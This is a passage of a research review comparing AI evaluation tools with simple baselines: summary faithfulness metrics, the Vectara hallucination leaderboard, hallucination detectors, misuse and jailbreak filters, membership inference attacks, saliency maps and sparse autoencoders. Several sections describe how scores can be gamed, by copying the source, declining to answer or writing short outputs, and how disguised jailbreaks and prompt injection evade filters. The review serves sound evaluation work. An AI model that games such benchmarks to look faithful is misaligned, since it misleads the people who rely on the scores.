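With 200 articles per system, each score has a sampling error of about two points. The shortfalls of 1.2 and 0.6 could therefore be due to chance, and the safest conclusion is that neither method showed an advantage over the controls. On the other dataset, how-to instructions from WikiHow, DAE training was above the curve and Loss Truncation was below it. The paper's WikiHow tables give inconsistent scores for ordinary BART, so only the direction of those results is worth quoting.

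When Ladhak and colleagues used the human ratings to pick the best of the four controls' headlines for each article, faithfulness reached 98% at a coverage of 63.6%, about 17 points above the curve. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they used the same ratings to choose the headlines and to score them. The selector in the table is a realistic version of this method. It is a classifier trained on the human ratings, and for each article it picks the headline that copies least among those it classifies as faithful. It was about as faithful as ordinary BART and copied much less, but it needs four summarizers and several hundred rated summaries.

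### Copied spans as a rival to learned metrics

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers train programs to score faithfulness automatically. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared two of these metrics, FactCC and DAE, with density alone. FactCC is a classifier trained on correct sentences and artificially corrupted ones. DAE, which the training method above uses, checks whether the source supports each grammatical link between words in the summary. The paper tested the metrics on human ratings of 16 news summarizers, one of which just copied the first three sentences of the article.

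Density agreed with the human ratings of individual summaries about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC. Both learned metrics also correlated much more strongly with density (0.76 for DAE and 0.59 for FactCC) than with the human ratings (0.38 and 0.36). Durmus and colleagues found the same pattern in chatbot replies that were supposed to stick to a Wikipedia passage.

These correlations do not prove that the metrics were measuring copying. Copied text really is more faithful, so a perfect metric would also correlate with density, and noise in the human ratings lowers every correlation with them. Durmus and colleagues ran a more informative test, checking how often each metric gave the higher score to whichever of two summarizers people had rated more faithful. They then repeated the test using only systems that rephrased a lot and still scored above 4.5 out of 5 with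 human raters, as the best systems of the time did.

| Metric | Correct on all pairs | Correct among faithful systems that rephrase |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial metric | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Among the better systems, both learned metrics did worse than chance. Their good overall accuracy came from distinguishing systems that copy heavily from systems that rephrase heavily, which counting copied spans does just as well.

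Durmus and colleagues tried to correct this failure with the adversarial metric. They trained a classifier on FactCC's data and attached a second component to predict density from the classifier's internal representation. Training pushed the classifier to make that prediction fail, so that it would rely less on copying when judging faithfulness. It got 59.2% of the harder pairs right, compared with 27.7% for an otherwise identical classifier without the second component. This is the best evidence that reliance on copying caused the failure. However, 59.2% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and 16 systems yield only 120 pairs in total, with fewer in the harder group.

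The systems in both papers are now outdated. Present-day assistants summarize on request without training on a particular set of headlines, and a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt usually evaluates faithfulness better than FactCC or DAE. But developers still rank models by faithfulness scores that copying the source would maximize.

### The Vectara leaderboard

Since November 2023, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* has ranked language models by how often they add unsupported claims when summarizing a document. Vectara, which sells AI search and question-answering tools to businesses, scores the summaries with its own detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). Each summary gets a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

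The notes to the first edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* acknowledged that a program that copied from the source would get a perfect score. The August 2025 edition repeats this, agrees that the metric is easy to game, and advises against using it on its own. The hallucination rates it lists range from 0.6% for Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B to 29.9% for the much older Falcon-7B. If the detector, HHEM, would pass every copied text, then every listed model did worse than copying. Vectara argues that it would by definition, but a detector can make mistakes, and the table doesn't include a copying program to test this.

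Vectara argues that nobody built these models to win the leaderboard, and that a model that only copied would be bad at everything else. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about outright cheating, but it doesn't address the problem Ladhak and colleagues raised. A developer who works honestly to reduce hallucinations may end up with a model that copies somewhat more, and may then report the whole drop in hallucinations as better understanding.

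Vectara replaced the test in late 2025 because the leading models had nearly the same scores. The old test used 1,000 short documents, while the new one uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), including legal, medical and technical texts. Hallucination rates rose sharply on the new test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, while Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%, as was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had scored 2.4% on the old test. These figures are from the new test's launch, so they leave out models released in 2026.

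Flash-Lite may be more careful than Gemini 3 Pro, or it may just stay closer to the original wording. Vectara publishes each model's answer rate and average summary length, but no measure of copying. It released the summaries from the old test, so anyone could calculate their coverage and density, but the articles in the new test are private.

Not answering is the other easy way to avoid hallucinating. Vectara's old test scored models only on the 831 documents that every model had summarized. Vectara now scores each model on whatever articles that model answered, and the prompt supplies a sentence for declining. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10 of every 100 articles and declines five of those ten. Its hallucination rate falls from 10% to 5 out of 95, or 5.3%. Vectara reports the answer rate so that readers can spot this, and its launch chart of the 25 best models left out any that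 answered fewer than 95% of the articles, a cutoff that the model in this example would just meet.

Length also affects the hallucination rate, because the rate counts summaries with at least one hallucination. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a summary with five claims contains an error 4.9% of the time and one with ten claims 9.6% of the time. On the old test, average summary length ranged from 21 to 202 words. The new prompt limits summaries to under 20% of the original's length, which rules out copying a whole article. A model could still copy the first three sentences of any article longer than about 375 words, since three news sentences come to about 75 words. The limit is only an instruction, and Vectara's account of the scoring includes no penalty for ignoring it.

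### FaithJudge

A leaderboard's reliability also depends on its detector's accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Tamber, Bao and colleagues, including some of Vectara's own researchers, tested HHEM and other detectors on FaithBench. This dataset has 75 articles, each with ten summaries written by language models from 2023 and 2024 and labeled by people. The best existing detector, OpenAI's o3-mini with a standard prompt, reached a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. With a different prompt, the same model reached 82.6% on summaries from BART and other models of its time. Part of the difference comes from the choice of articles, since FaithBench uses ones on which earlier detectors had disagreed.

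Their alternative, FaithJudge, shows o3-mini worked examples before it judges a summary. These are other summaries of the same article, in which people have marked each hallucination and the relevant part of the source. In the test, o3-mini was given nine annotated summaries and judged the tenth. Balanced accuracy was 84.0%, up from 68.8% without the examples. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with clear hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 clean ones. Because the model was the same in both cases, the improvement comes from the human annotations and not from a stronger judge.

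The ranking of models also improved. Of the 45 pairs among the ten models, the old Vectara leaderboard ordered 16 differently from the human ratings, and FaithJudge ordered six differently. Ranking matters more to most readers than accuracy on single summaries, since people use a leaderboard to choose between models.

FaithJudge needs human annotations for every article it uses, so applying it to new articles takes more work than applying HHEM. Tamber and colleagues also left density and coverage out of their main comparison of detectors, so we don't know how close a count of copied spans could come to the 84%. FaithBench would be a good dataset for testing this, because all of its summaries come from models that rephrase.

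A system can also score well on FaithJudge by copying part of the source. FaithJudge counts a response as hallucinated if the response fails to summarize the article in any meaningful way, which might penalize a model that pasted in the whole text. But the first three sentences of a news story do summarize it, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a system that copied parts of an article would technically avoid hallucinations.

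### Whether copying is a fair standard

A developer might object that copying is faithful only because it skips the hard part of the job, which is shortening the text. The objection is right about verbatim copying, which doesn't produce a summary. Scoring below a verbatim copy on faithfulness therefore doesn't make a model with a 3% hallucination rate a worse summarizer.

The trade-off curve largely avoids the problem, because its controls condense the source. On Gigaword they turn a sentence of about 31 words into a headline. The headlines they were trained on average 8.0 to 8.4 words in all four groups, so the control that copies most should shorten the text about as much as the one that copies least. A harder task therefore can't explain why a method falls below the curve.

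The WikiHow controls are less evenly matched. The average training summary shrinks from 7.6 words in the group with the least copying to 5.5 in the group with the most, while the average article grows from 51 words to 92. Shorter summaries contain fewer claims, so some of the extra faithfulness at the high-copying end of the curve may come from brevity.

The curve also doesn't measure whether a summary selects important information. A headline that accurately copied a trivial detail would score as well as one that copied the main point, so evaluators need a separate measure of content. Coverage is a crude measure of rephrasing, because a system can rearrange a source's own words into a false claim, as the bridge example showed. The method also needs training data in which some summaries copy much more than others, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model on sorted data. They could instead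 ask the model for summaries at several levels of copying and draw the curve from those, which would at least show whether a new version had improved or only moved along the old curve.

Judging a system by its distance from the curve also assumes that rephrasing is valuable. Someone reading a summary of a contract or a hospital discharge note may prefer clumsy sentences to wrong ones. For that reader, the best system in the Gigaword table is the control that copies most, at 89.2%. Ladhak and colleagues agree that if faithfulness were the only goal, a more extractive system would be enough.

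## Detectors of false and harmful text compared with length, word overlap and a plain question

A hallucination detector takes a question and a language model's answer, and gives a score that should be higher when the answer is false. Unlike summary checkers, these detectors usually have no source document to compare the text with. They rely on signals from the model, such as the probability it assigned to the words in its answer, how much its answers to the same question vary, or its internal activations. The baseline that takes the least computation is a count of the words in the answer.

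### How semantic entropy works

Farquhar and colleagues published one of the best-known detectors, semantic entropy, in *Nature*, in 2024. It assumes that a model that is making something up will make up something different each time. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
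3. Calculate the share p of answers in each group, and measure the spread.

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Suppose a model is asked ten times when a novel came out, and it answers 1813 seven times, 1811 twice and 1815 once. The entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 if all ten differed. The detector uses higher entropy as a sign that a hallucination is more likely.

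The method misses errors that a model repeats consistently. A model that has learned a popular myth may give the same false answer ten times, which gives an entropy of 0. The method also requires ten extra answers per question, so it should clearly beat a word count to justify the extra computation.

### Word-overlap labels and answer length

Testing a detector requires answers already marked true or false. Many papers produced these labels automatically with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and in a reference answer. The score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this series makes up. By convention, an answer that scores below 0.3 is labeled a hallucination.

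This works badly when the reference is short. If the reference is "1813", the correct answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." has one matching word out of 12, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, and is labelled a "hallucination". A correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1) against a one-word reference, so any correct answer of six or more words fails. A detector that only counts words will do very well on labels like these.

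*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared two ways of judging whether a model's answer is correct. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. The researchers labeled every answer once with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and once by asking GPT-4o-mini whether the answer agreed with the reference. When Mistral answered the NQ-Open questions without seeing any example answers, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of its answers correct and GPT-4o-mini marked 39.0% correct.

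To find out which labels were better, three people rated 200 of Mistral's answers. Agreement with their ratings was 0.723 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. The researchers say they picked answers on which the two methods disagreed, which would exaggerate ROUGE-L's faults. The methods can't have disagreed on all 200, though, because the paper also reports a recall of 95.7% for both, and two methods that always disagree can't both detect the same hallucination. GPT-4o-mini's labels are better, but on this difficult sample the raters accepted about a quarter of the answers it labelled as hallucinations.

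The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the three datasets. "With examples" means the prompt included five short sample answers, which make brief answers more likely. Perplexity is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to its own words, and Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal activations vary across the ten answers.

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini labels | Mistral with examples, GPT-4o-mini labels | Llama, GPT-4o-mini labels | Llama with examples, GPT-4o-mini labels |
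|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.693 | 0.643 | 0.671 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.864 | 0.645 | 0.713 | 0.680 | 0.721 |
| Spread of lengths over ten answers | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.751 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.773 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.747 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.635 | 0.725 | 0.784 |

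With ROUGE-L labels, the length of a single Mistral answer outperformed every other detector in the study. With the better labels, its score fell to 0.644, and semantic entropy scored highest at 0.712. Length had therefore come first mostly because the ROUGE-L labels were faulty, and semantic entropy detects something that a word count misses.

Length still did better than guessing, because false answers tended to be longer. The paper's claim that length rivals semantic entropy holds only when the prompt includes examples. With examples, the best length rule came within about 0.02 of semantic entropy for both models. Those rules also need ten answers, so they save only the work of grouping them. The length of a single answer, which takes no extra computation, trailed semantic entropy by 0.04 to 0.12. Eigenscore's extra computation is harder to justify. On Mistral, its scores had a correlation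 of 0.89 with length, and it barely beat the length of a single answer.

The paper's most striking figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity on Mistral's answers to the Google questions. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and the paper divides the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives a drop of 31%. Neither percentage accounts for the 0.5 that guessing would score. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, so it lost about three-quarters of its apparent ability.

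### Length as a warning sign in X-ray reports

The evidence for length seems stronger in a medical test. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, showed 856 chest X-rays to six models that can interpret images. They prompted each model three times per image, to describe all findings, to answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and to suggest possible diagnoses. They counted an output as hallucinated if it reported a finding absent from the image's labels or missed a labeled one. A statistical model that used only the output's length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the stated confidence, the type of prompt and the complexity of the case raised the AUROC only to 0.858.

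Much of length's success in detecting hallucinations comes from mixing outputs from the three prompts. On average, about 95% of the outputs that suggested diagnoses contained a hallucination, and these outputs were long. The yes-or-no answers were short, and about 33% contained one. Based on Wang and Li's published rates, a rule that ignored the output and used only which prompt the model had received would have an AUROC of about 0.84, as good as length's.

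Length scored 0.449 on the yes-or-no answers, slightly worse than guessing. It scored 0.645 on the descriptions and 0.789 on the diagnoses. But the diagnosis score partly reflects which model wrote the output, because about two-thirds of the clean outputs in that group came from BiomedCLIP, which picks findings from a fixed list and writes only about 128 characters.

The 0.843 may also apply to only some of the outputs. Wang and Li report an AUROC of 0.782 for raw length over all of them. A standard logistic model with one input ranks cases in the same order as the input itself, so the two figures should match on the same data. A hospital that uses one model with one kind of prompt should test length on its own outputs before relying on it.

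### A text-similarity control for hallucination tests

Even with accurate labels, a test can give away its answers through their wording. HaluEval, a popular test of hallucination detectors, pairs correct answers with false ones written by ChatGPT. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, checked whether wording alone could separate the two. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B, using six test sets, and added a control that involves no language model:

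text similarity = cos(tfidf(false answer), tfidf(reference answer))

The tfidf function turns a text into a list of word counts in which rare words carry more weight. The cosine of two such lists is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if the texts share no words. This control reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on a medical set and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

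The control is meant to expose a flawed test by showing that surface wording correlates with the labels. It cannot be used as a detector because it needs the reference answer, and anyone who has that can check the model's answer directly. The printed formula also gives one number per pair of answers, so it is unclear how it ranks a true answer against a false one. A classifier trained on the wording of the answers, without the reference, would be a fairer comparison because it would have the same information as a real detector.

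Hussain and Kantarcioglu found more direct evidence in their own detector, DRIFT, which scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions. Most of DRIFT's apparent skill came from the test's use of ready-made answers.

Two of the six test sets consist of answers that models wrote freely. In one, RAGTruth, models answered from supplied documents, and experts marked the unsupported claims. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which would make them all about as good as guessing. But their main results table lists 0.39 for a method named PRISM and 0.78 for one that measures how activations vary over ten answers. The other methods' scores fall within or very near the stated range. If the 0.78 is correct, RAGTruth is not the unsolved problem that the paper describes.

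On the second set, HaluBench, two detectors clearly worked. Both are probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. SAPLMA, from 2023, uses a single layer and scored 0.911. DRIFT compares four layers and scored 0.915. Both averaged 0.879 across 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, so SAPLMA did just as well as DRIFT despite being older and simpler.

The text control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so wording could account for part of the probes' success, although a diagram in the paper puts the control's score near 0.50. The probes also learned from labeled HaluBench examples, and what DRIFT learned there did not carry over to RAGTruth, where it scored 0.52.

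PARALLAX tests semantic entropy with a probe that tries to predict the entropy from a single answer. The probe scored 0.62 on HaluBench and 0.52 on RAGTruth. The original method, which uses ten answers, might do better, so these scores don't settle how well semantic entropy works. SelfCheckGPT, which generates ten more answers and looks for contradictions among them, scored 0.54 on both datasets.

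### Misuse filters compared with asking a general model

Some detectors check for harm instead of falsehood. Several companies offer filters that read a user's request before the chatbot answers and block it if it is harmful. The simple baseline is to ask an ordinary language model whether the request is harmful.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, ran this comparison on a benchmark called BELLS. They told six general models to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, with no explanation. The test had 330 harmful requests, 330 benign ones, and about 4,200 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise, for example in code or inside a story. The score is:

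BELLS score = ¼ × (disguised requests caught) + ¼ × (direct requests caught) + ½ × (1 − false alarm rate)

A filter that flags everything scores 0.5, and so does one that flags nothing, so 0.5 is the floor.

| System | Disguised requests caught | Direct requests caught | False alarms | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain question | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
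| Mistral Large, plain question | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The paper swaps the headings of its two detection columns. The table here corrects the order, because the paper's breakdown by type of harm shows that LLM Guard caught almost no direct requests. The swap doesn't affect the scores, because both columns have equal weight.

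All six general models scored higher than all five filters, but the narrowest gap, between Mistral Large and NeMo, is well within the margin of error. NeMo also works by prompting a language model, but it sends GPT-3.5 an elaborate prompt instead of a plain question. GPT-4 with a one-line instruction scored 0.106 higher than NeMo, which suggests that the underlying model mattered more than the prompt.

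The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which were built to detect jailbreaks rather than harmful content in general. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a filter in real use receives both kinds of request. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage, because it wrote the first draft of the labels. That advantage can't explain why Claude and Grok also beat the filters, or why LLM Guard missed nearly every direct request.

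A commenter on *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the researchers' forum post summarizing the work, pointed out that having a model check every request to itself roughly doubles the computation. The researchers suggested using a smaller model from the same company, which they guessed would add about 10%, but they had not tested this. The same commenter thought the benign prompts were too easy to reveal false alarms. They include "Have you heard of the term schadenfreude?", which no reasonable filter would block. Another commenter reported a similar result from a separate project, in which general models given a few examples beat specialized filters of about the same size.

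### A later test with newer filters

The filters have since improved. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and also measured their speed and cost. On direct requests, the best specialized filter, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, caught 94.9% of harmful ones with no false alarms. The best general model given a plain question, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% with 0.3% false alarms, a difference that was not statistically significant. The filter took 0.19 seconds per request and the general model 0.72.

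Disguised requests gave the opposite result. This test also counted false alarms on benign requests in the same disguises, which the earlier BELLS score left out. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of the benign ones. Its balanced accuracy is about 57%, not far above the 50% that flagging everything would score. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%, for a balanced accuracy of about 87%. All five dedicated detectors averaged more than 25% false alarms. Waibl and colleagues conclude that these detectors respond to the disguise rather than the harm.

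Whether that is a failure depends on who disguises their prompts. One commenter on the forum post argued that ordinary users don't write jailbreaks, so blocking a disguised pancake recipe does little harm. The researchers answered that fiction writers and others have innocent reasons for writing convoluted prompts. A company could settle this for its own product by measuring false alarms on real traffic, which neither benchmark includes.

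Dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. PIGuard caught 92.1% of these attacks with 0.3% false alarms, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But the general models were asked the usual question about harm, and an injected instruction may not be harmful in itself. Asking them whether the text contains hidden instructions would be a fairer baseline, and Waibl and colleagues acknowledge it might narrow the gap.

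The later test also had a leak, which its makers found because a score looked too good. In the first run, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful requests and easily beat the other systems, but a different Mistral model had written some of those requests. After another model paraphrased the synthetic requests, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

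### Detecting training data without consulting the model

A third kind of detector, usually called a membership inference attack, tries to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. This matters to copyright holders and to researchers who suspect that the training data included a test's answers. The attack typically measures how much probability the model assigns to the text, on the theory that it assigns more to text it was trained on. The natural baseline is a model-blind rule, which guesses from the text alone. If the evaluation is sound, such a rule can do no better than chance.

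In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) beat the best published attack on all eight tests they examined, using rules that ignore the model. In the clearest case, WikiMIA, the "members" (texts assumed to be in the training data) are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the "non-members" are pages from 2023 or later. The best published attack caught 43.2% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. A rule that extracts every date from the text and guesses "member" if none is later than 2022 caught 52.3%. A classifier trained on the words in 80% of the pages and tested on the rest caught 94.7%.

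Choosing texts from closer dates reduces the problem but does not remove it. One test used physics, mathematics and computer science papers from arXiv, with members from February 2023 and non-members from March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to mention "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month. At a 1% false alarm rate, a rule based on telltale words caught 2.7% of members, and the best attack caught 2.5%.

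That margin of 0.2 points is too small to mean much, and two of the other seven margins are also below one point. The word classifiers also had an advantage, because they learned from labeled examples from the same test, which many attacks don't use. The tests are still flawed, because a rule that doesn't use the model can beat chance only if the two sets of texts differ for reasons unrelated to training. A good score on these tests is therefore not evidence that an attack extracts anything from the model. The attacks might still work on a fair test.

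*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a fairer test. It uses models whose developers published the training data, the order in which the model read it, and copies of the model saved partway through training. Text that the model read before a given copy was saved is a member for that copy, and text it read afterward is a non-member. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups should not differ in date or topic. Model-blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505, close to chance, as they should on a fair test. Six published attacks on Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513, which is no better than chance given a standard error of about 0.013.

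These results cover attacks that need little compute, run on fairly small models that were trained on each text about once. It may be easier to detect that a passage was in the training data if the model was trained on it hundreds of times. Wang and colleagues also cite Hayes and colleagues (2026), who succeeded with a much stronger attack. That attack requires training many comparison models, which took too much compute to include in the benchmark.

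Flawed tests have remained common. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports running simple model-blind classifiers on several recent tests and finding severe differences between members and non-members in most of them. It proposes treating the model-blind score as a lower bound that any attack must beat. That is a useful minimum, but an attack could beat it by combining clues in the text with a little real information from the model, and its score would not show how much each contributed.

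*OLMo-Detect* (2026) has two versions with the same non-members. The first uses members that match them in text quality, date range and vocabulary, while the second uses randomly chosen members. Running an attack on both versions shows how much of its score depends on the mismatch between members and non-members. The tests use OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the largest Pythia model in the earlier comparison.

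## Explanations of a model's internals compared with random networks and plain prompting

Explanations of a neural network's internals are harder to check than a detector of false statements. People have already marked which statements are false, but nobody has a set of correct answers for what happens inside a network. A common check is a randomized control, which runs the same analysis on a network or component whose weights are random and so contain nothing learned in training. If the method still produces a convincing explanation, then a convincing explanation is weak evidence about what a trained network has learned. Explanations that are supposed to be useful can also be compared with simpler methods, such as telling a model in plain words what to do.

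### Saliency maps and untrained networks

A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered to an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind, the gradient map, records how much a small change to each pixel would change the classifier's output. Guided backpropagation is a variant that produces cleaner pictures by setting negative values to zero at many steps of the calculation.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the classifier at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block at a time from output to input, and recalculated the map for the same photo after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a network to memorize the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true ones.

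The gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, and so did maps from GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight in the network was random. Two other methods produced maps of a bird that still showed its outline after several blocks had random weights, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, no longer matched the original map.

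Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Someone judging by eye could therefore accept a line drawing of a bird as an explanation of how a network recognizes birds.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outcome of comparing trained and random networks depends on the task. When a photo contains one centered object, the correct map for a trained network highlights that object. A random network's map may highlight it too, because there is little else in the picture. The similarity between the two maps would then not show whether the saliency method works.

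They designed tasks on which the maps for a trained network and a random network ought to differ. In one task, each image showed two photos side by side, one from each of two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Both gradient maps and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both halves of the image for a random one. Guided backpropagation therefore passed the same kind of test it had failed on ordinary photos.

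The evidence for this reply is mostly a set of example pictures, but they are clear enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. It may still be uninformative on ordinary photos. If a trained and an untrained network give the same map for those photos, the map can't help anyone debug the trained one, whatever the reason for the match. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the network. They object that the test is too weak to rank methods, because both methods pass once the task is suitable.

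### How a sparse autoencoder works

Research on language models has moved from pixels to internal activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each piece of text. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024, each list has 2,304 numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites the list x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

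x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction in activation space, and b is a constant. Each z is the strength of one feature in the current text, and nearly all are zero. The SAE's encoder calculates the strengths from x, and its decoder holds the directions and adds them up. Training adjusts both so that the sum comes close to x while few features are active.

Researchers hope that each feature stands for a concept the model uses, such as legal terminology. But the training directly rewards only an accurate sum with few active features, and many different dictionaries might achieve that.

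### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

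They measured the quality of the sums by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the SAE) / (average squared error of always answering with the mean)

This is a skill score with a constant answer as its baseline. The measure of whether the SAEs had found the true features was the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

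When all features were equally common, three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was solvable. A design could therefore reconstruct the data well without finding its features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because it strictly limits the number of active features for every data point, while the others are more flexible.

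In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about 6% of the data points and others in only a few per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Those percentages are low partly because most of the features were rare. Under the paper's frequency formula, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature appearances (the paper does not calculate this figure). An SAE that found only those features would still describe a good part of a typical data point, but it would be much less useful for finding a rare, dangerous behavior.

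### Three partly random autoencoders

Real language models come with no list of true features, so researchers rely on indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues used three besides explained variance:

- **Interpretability.** GPT-4o-mini writes a description of a feature from texts that activate it strongly. A separate copy then uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5.
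- **Probing.** The test picks the feature that best separates texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and trains a classifier on that feature alone. Guessing again scores 0.5.
- **Editing.** The test changes feature strengths so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone.

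One study compared fully trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with three controls. In the frozen decoder, the dictionary directions are random and fixed, so only the encoder learns. In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine which texts activate each feature are random and fixed, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn. In the soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

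The table gives the scores of BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, five features | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

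According to the paper's summary, random baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability and editing figures come from the soft-frozen decoder and the probing figure from the frozen decoder. No single control did well on every measure. Choosing the best control for each measure is a fair way to test whether that measure alone can certify an SAE, but it doesn't show that any one random SAE is as good as a trained one.

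The frozen decoder is the clearest test of random directions, and it came much closer to the trained SAE on probing than on editing. On single-feature probing, the trained SAE scored 0.221 above guessing and the frozen decoder 0.192, or 87% as much. Among 73,728 features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. Judging by the editing score's description, an edit that changed nothing would get about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the target fact and preserve all the others. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above that level and the frozen decoder 0.054, about a quarter as much.

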